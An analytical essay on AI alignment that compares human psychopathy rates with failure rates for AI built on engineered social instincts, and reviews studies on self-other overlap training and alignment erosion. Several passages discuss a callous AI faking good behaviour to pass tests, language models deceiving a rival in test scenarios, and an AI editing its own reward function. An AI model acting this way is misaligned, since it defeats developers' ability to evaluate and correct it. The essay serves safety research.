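The argument from psychopathy applies the human rate to the AI itself, which Althaus and his co-authors do not do. A machine with copied social instincts could turn out callous because its design is wrong, because something goes wrong as that one machine develops, or because its surroundings don't suit the design. The human rate is evidence about development and, to a lesser extent, surroundings, but it is almost no evidence about whether engineers would get the design right.

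### A food-sharing experiment

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) describes a small simulation that helps to tell these kinds of failure apart. It is based on a study in which a capuchin monkey with food could share it through a mesh with one that had none. In the simulation, one agent has the food and at each step either eats or passes some to its partner. An agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low energy at each step, and it stays low until it gets food. The run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

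The agent with the food learns by trial and error, and its reward depends on a quantity called drive, which is high when the agent is hungry. It earns reward when its drive falls. In one version, only the agent's own hunger counted. In another it could also see whether its partner was hungry, but its reward was the same as before. In a third, the researchers changed the formula for drive:

total drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

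The partner's hunger now counted half as much as the agent's own hunger. Agents in this version often passed food and sustained both themselves and their partners, while agents in the first two versions hardly ever passed any. In a harder version, the agent had to carry the food to its partner and infer the partner's state from its outward display. Pairs lasted about 350 steps if the agent only knew that its partner was hungry, and between 2,100 and 2,800 if the partner's hunger entered its own drive. An agent that notices hunger and does nothing is a reasonable, if simplified, picture of a psychopath who recognises distress without being troubled by it.

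The researchers chose the value 0.5. If they had typed 0, the agent would have ignored its partner, and with −0.5 it would have gained from its partner's hunger. Either value would have been a design error, meaning a fault in the specification that every copy built from it shares.

A developmental failure occurs when a sound specification goes wrong in one individual. Yoshida and Man ran each version 20 times, and the results varied despite identical code. Agents learned to read their partners by first learning how their own hunger affected their display. When the researchers skipped this training, pairs in one version lasted about 1,100 steps on average, give or take about 800. Evidently only some of these agents learned to share, and they did so by luck.

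The agents could read each other's hunger because the researchers gave both the same fixed link between hunger and display. An agent whose partner expressed hunger differently might pass food at the wrong times, even if its code was correct and its training had gone well. The experiment did not test this, but a machine that learned about feelings from its own could misread people in the same way.

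### Why the human rate leaves out design errors

Everyone rated with Hare's psychopathy checklist belongs to a species whose social drives work in most of its members. The rate of psychopathy therefore shows how often a working design goes wrong in an individual, through unlucky genes, chance or a bad childhood. It includes failures caused by unsuitable surroundings only when those surroundings occur in ordinary human lives. Most of the men of Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit that shot Jewish civilians in occupied Poland, would not have been rated as psychopaths.

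The rate of heart defects in babies doesn't predict whether a new artificial heart will work. The first patient to receive a permanent one, in 1982, lived for 112 days. At the time, nobody knew how to build a machine that could do a heart's job for years.

Evolution presumably produced failed designs too. If some early variant of the social drives left most of its carriers callous in groups that depended on cooperation, it probably died out, so today's surveys can't include it. An engineer's first attempt is more like one of those variants than like a modern human.

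In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes argues that people see it as a strange anomaly when someone treats others as objects to exploit, the way one might use a car engine. He thinks this intuition comes from Approval Reward, and that exploitation would be the obvious default in a mind without such a drive. If he is right, the 1% psychopathy rate measures how often people depart from a caring default that engineers would first have to create.

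Combining the two risks, the chance that a given copy is callous is d + (1 − d) × r, where d is the chance that the design is faulty and r is the share of copies that turn out callous when the design is sound. For simplicity, the formula assumes that a faulty design makes every copy callous. The table uses two values of r, the familiar 1% and the 0.05% that the liability-threshold model gives for people with exactly average genetic risk.

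| Chance of a faulty design | Total risk if r is 1% | Total risk if r is 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 2% | 1.05% |
| 5% | 6% | 5% |
| 20% | 21% | 20% |
| 50% | 50.5% | 50% |

The two columns differ twentyfold in the top row and hardly at all in the bottom three. So the long dispute about whether the human rate is 0.1% or 1% matters much only if engineers are nearly certain of their design.

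Nobody has measured d, but engineers would have to get many things right. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes divides the work into three parts. First, the machine needs concepts of human emotions, labelled so that its reward function can read them. He would like a detailed model of how human feelings work for this part, but no such model exists. Second, the machine has to use those concepts when it thinks about people. He would encourage this with detectors for faces and speech and a reward for paying attention to people. Third, those thoughts have to trigger something like Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, which he thinks would take both videos of people and live conversation with them. If each part independently had an 80% chance of working, all three would work only 51% of the time. The 80% is invented, but a plan with several untested parts can easily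 have a d far above 1%.

### Failing separately or together

Suppose that each machine has a 1% chance of turning out callous, independently of the others. The chance that all n machines are caring is then 0.99^n. For 10 machines that is about 90%, so the chance of at least one callous machine is about 10%. With 100 machines, the chance of at least one callous machine rises to 63%, and with 1,000 it is nearly certain that there will be one.

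With software, developers can train one machine and copy it. The copies start with everything the original learned, so if the original is callous, every copy will be too.

| Number of machines | At least one callous, if independent | At least one callous, if duplicates | All callous, if independent | All callous, if duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% | practically 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | practically 0 | 1% |
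| 1,000 | 99.996% | 1% | practically 0 | 1% |

The expected share of callous machines is 1% whether the machines are independent or duplicates of one another. Among 1,000 independent machines, between 3 and 20 would almost always be callous. Among 1,000 duplicates, there is a 99% chance that none would be callous and a 1% chance that all would be.

Whether independent failures or identical copies are more dangerous depends on how much damage one callous machine can do. Human societies cope with psychopaths because other people can notice them, warn one another and call the police. If machines could restrain one another in the same way, independent failures would be much safer, since 990 caring machines would face about ten callous ones. But if a single callous machine could do irreversible harm before anyone stopped it, identical copies would be safer, because a 1% chance that all of them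 are callous is better than near certainty that at least one independent machine is. Byrnes leans towards the second scenario for superintelligence. He thinks one system may end up far ahead of everyone else, and he doubts that any plan can avoid a single point of failure.

Real copies would probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Machines trained separately from one specification would share any errors in its design, but developmental failures would vary from machine to machine. If the design had a 20% chance of being faulty and 1% of machines failed in development, there would be a 20% chance that all 1,000 machines were callous and an 80% chance that about ten were. Duplicates would also become different from one another after release if each kept learning from its own experience.

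Language models give a little evidence of how much separate training runs have in common. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) further trained the model Qwen3-32B on unethical answers to a range of scenarios, three times with the same recipe, and the three resulting models behaved nearly identically on the paper's measures. If that is typical, separate training runs of a model would rarely fail independently. But three runs are very few, and all three started from the same model, so they already shared most of what they had learned.

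### How many trials a claim needs

Developers would presumably test their machines before release. Suppose they train n machines independently and none turns out callous. If the true rate of callousness were 1%, this would happen with probability 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 300 machines. So they would need about 300 machines without a failure to claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to claim that it is below 0.1%. If one machine failed, they would need about 470 to claim a rate below 1%.

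A thousand duplicates count as one trial here because they all come from one training run. Testing them in a thousand different situations gives a much better picture of how that machine behaves, but no information about how the next machine trained from the same specification would turn out.

Trials are much better at catching some faults than others. Suppose a developer trains 300 machines and watches each of them in a simulated town. A design error that showed up there would appear in nearly every machine, so three or four trials would reveal it. She needs 300 to catch rare developmental failures. The fault she should worry about most is one that appears only outside the town, perhaps when a machine has more power than anyone in the town, and no number of trials there would reveal it.

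This limits how far testing can reduce the risk of a design error. Suppose the chance of a faulty design is 20% before testing, and half of all faulty designs would look fine in the town. Among 100 such projects, 80 have a sound design and pass, and 10 have a faulty design and pass. A project that passes therefore still has an 11% chance of a faulty design, roughly ten times the human rate of psychopathy.

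The 300 trials also depend on the developer being able to tell a callous machine from a caring one. Suppose her test classifies each kind correctly 90% of the time, and 1% of 10,000 separately trained machines are callous. Then 10 of the 100 callous machines pass, along with 8,910 of the 9,900 caring ones. Callous machines make up about 0.11% of those that pass, roughly a ninth of their original share. However, the test also rejects 990 caring machines, which make up 92% of all rejects.

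A callous machine that understood it was being tested could behave well to pass. If all 100 callous machines did so, they would pass alongside the 8,910 caring ones, and 1.1% of the machines that passed would be callous, slightly worse than with no test. If half of them did, the share would be about 0.6%. A second test would reduce the share further only if machines that passed the first by pretending could not pass the second in the same way.

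### What engineers can do that evolution could not

Engineers can repeat a trial quickly. In human evolution, each generation took about 25 years, whereas a brain-like AGI running at the speed Byrnes expects could grow up in about a week. He also assumes that training one from scratch would take far less computing power than most people imagine, in which case 300 trials might be feasible. But needing so little computing power would also make the technology easy to copy. He expects other groups to build their own brain-like AGI within a year or two of the first, and quite possibly within months, so a careful developer might not have long to test.

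Programmers could also record everything that happens in a simulated brain while it watches someone suffer. A psychologist has to infer a prisoner's concern for others from an interview and his files, and brain scans have not helped much. One of Byrnes's suggestions for the emotion concepts depends on this access. The machine would form its own concepts of people's feelings by watching a great many videos of them, and the programmers would then have to find the right concepts and label them. He sees an unsolved problem in keeping the labels accurate as the machine goes on learning.

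Engineers can leave out drives that evolution put in. In Byrnes's sketch of the brain, an innate setting marks another person as a friend or an enemy, which determines whether that person's suffering feels bad or good. An engineer could fix the setting on "friend" so that the machine would never enjoy anyone's pain. Byrnes thinks the machine could still stand up to bullies out of sympathy for their victims. But the circuit works by briefly simulating what the other person feels, and he worries that a machine without a major human emotion might simulate people badly. Engineers might therefore have to keep a little spite, or include it only during training.

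Engineers' largest advantage may be that they can copy a machine that turned out well. A clone of an unusually kind woman would have her genes but not her childhood or her luck, so some of her clones would still turn out callous. A copy of a trained machine also keeps the effects of its training and of any luck along the way. But developers have to choose the right machine to copy. If they pick the highest scorer out of 300 on a test that a callous machine can fake, they may pick a callous machine that fakes well, and every copy would then be callous too.

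### What engineers lack

Engineers would also have an incomplete account of the drives. Byrnes hopes to improve it by studying why people's personalities differ, on the theory that the same innate drives are stronger in some people than in others. Research on psychopathy might help explain what happens when drives are weak, but it would not show what happens when a machine has a drive that no person has had, or has two familiar drives in an unfamiliar balance.

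New conditions would be harder for a machine to handle than they were for our ancestors, because they would arrive faster. Byrnes describes a dilemma about how a machine should learn what is good and bad. If its makers keep correcting it with labelled examples, it will eventually meet situations, such as those created by new technology, in which the labels no longer match what its makers meant. If they stop correcting it, it will go on learning about the world, and its old lessons will gradually lose their original meaning. He notes that human societies face the same choice. He finds both options unacceptable, but for now he leans towards continuing to correct the machine.

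Of the handicaps engineered copies face, changes after release have the most evidence, though it comes from language models. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained good behaviour into a model, then trained it further on harmless examples. The extra training could erase the good behaviour while leaving the model's abilities intact, so a company that tested only those abilities would miss the loss.

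*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports something similar. It studies an effect in which training a model to write insecure code makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. For comparison, the researchers also trained models on secure code, and some of those became less aligned too. The models that started out best aligned tended to lose the most alignment during training on insecure code (a correlation of −0.60). The researchers suggest that well-aligned models may be fragile under any further training. Part of the pattern could arise because a model that starts near the top of a scale has more room to fall.

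These results may not carry over to copied instincts. Further training changes what a language model has learned, and nothing in the model restores good behaviour afterwards. A drive in a reward function would keep operating, much as an adult who moves to a rough district still feels bad when a friend is hurt. But a machine might edit its own reward function or build successors without the drive. Byrnes expects a machine that truly cared to want to keep caring, but he says he has not thought about this very carefully.

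### Overlap between self and other

The best-known attempt to give a language model something like empathy comes from AE Studio, an American software company. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) starts from the overlap between the brain's responses to one's own pain and to other people's. This overlap tends to be weaker in people with psychopathic traits, and it is stronger than usual in people who have done something extremely altruistic. The researchers asked whether a similar overlap could make a model more honest.

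The researchers wrote pairs of nearly identical prompts. In one, the model plans to steal something and has to recommend a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob has the same plan, and the model has to recommend a room to him. They measured the model's internal activity on each prompt at one point in the network, then adjusted the model to make the two patterns more alike. They hoped this would make the model less inclined to lie to Bob, since it has no reason to lie to itself.

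In the main test, the model and Bob both want to steal a valuable object, and Bob asks which room it is in. An answer counts as deceptive if it sends him to the room with the cheap object. In another scenario they are rivals in a treasure hunt, and a third involves a hidden key that would let someone escape. The table shows how often each model gave a deceptive answer before and after the training, averaged over five training runs.

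| Scenario | Mistral, 7 billion parameters | Gemma 2, 27 billion | CalmeRys, 78 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar | 73.6% to 17.3% | 100% to 9.4% | 100% to 2.7% |
| Treasure hunt | 100% to 99.7% | 100% to 0% | 99.6% to 0% |
| Escape room | 98.8% to 59.2% | 98.8% to 6.6% | 100% to 0.5% |

Asking the models to be honest with Bob made almost no difference. On a general test of ability scored out of 10, the smallest model did as well as before, and the two larger ones lost less than half a point. All three could still describe what Bob believed when it differed from the information they had, although the largest model's accuracy fell from 100% to 95%.

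The reductions are large, and the treasure hunt is good evidence that the two bigger models learned more than the right answer to one puzzle. The smallest model learned almost nothing that carried over to the treasure hunt. The starting rates seem sensitive to the details of the test, since the workshop abstract of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports a fall from 95.2% to 15.9% for the same small model.

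None of these percentages is comparable with the 1% rate of psychopathy, which is a share of people rather than of answers. A person who lied in 2.7% of conversations might still be kind. A comparable failure rate would be the share of training runs that produced a bad model, but there were only five runs for each model. Five successes out of five show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 45%.

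Deceiving Bob is also a strange sign of callousness, since he is a burglar and a caring person might well send him to the wrong room. The test usefully measures whether the model tells a rival the truth, but not whether it would give anything up for someone else's sake.

Carauleanu and colleagues also tested the idea on simple simulated agents that move around a flat space. One agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal, and the other follows it. The researchers rewarded some of the leading agents for luring the follower to the wrong landmark. After overlap training, these agents behaved much like honest ones, even though the reward for luring was still in place.

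In the same setting, the amount of overlap inside an agent distinguished deceptive agents from honest ones. Accuracy averaged 94% with a few hundred episodes of data and reached 100% with more. The researchers call overlap a hard-to-fake measure, which developers would need for screening machines. But these were tiny networks that had no information about being measured. And if developers train a machine to have high overlap, they can no longer use overlap as independent evidence that it is honest.

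Overlap training changes how a finished model represents other people but gives it no lasting reward for anyone's well-being, so it is a long way from copying an instinct. Yoshida and Man came closer, because they put another agent's hunger into the reward. But they invented the formula and chose its strength by hand, and their agents were very small networks in a world containing almost nothing but food. Copying an instinct would require working out a circuit in the human brain, writing it into a reward function, training a capable system with it, and comparing the result with people.

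As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published an observed failure rate for engineered copies of social instincts, so there is none to compare with the human rate. In 2022, three volunteers from Hamburg took up Byrnes's call to reverse-engineer human social instincts. *brain like agi project aintelope* sets out their plan to show that a few simple instincts can produce prosocial behaviour in groups of simulated agents, but reports no results. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) describes one model that simulates pain and imitates the human mirror neuron system, brain cells that respond both to one's own actions and to other people's. The paper calls such approaches "still rudimentary".
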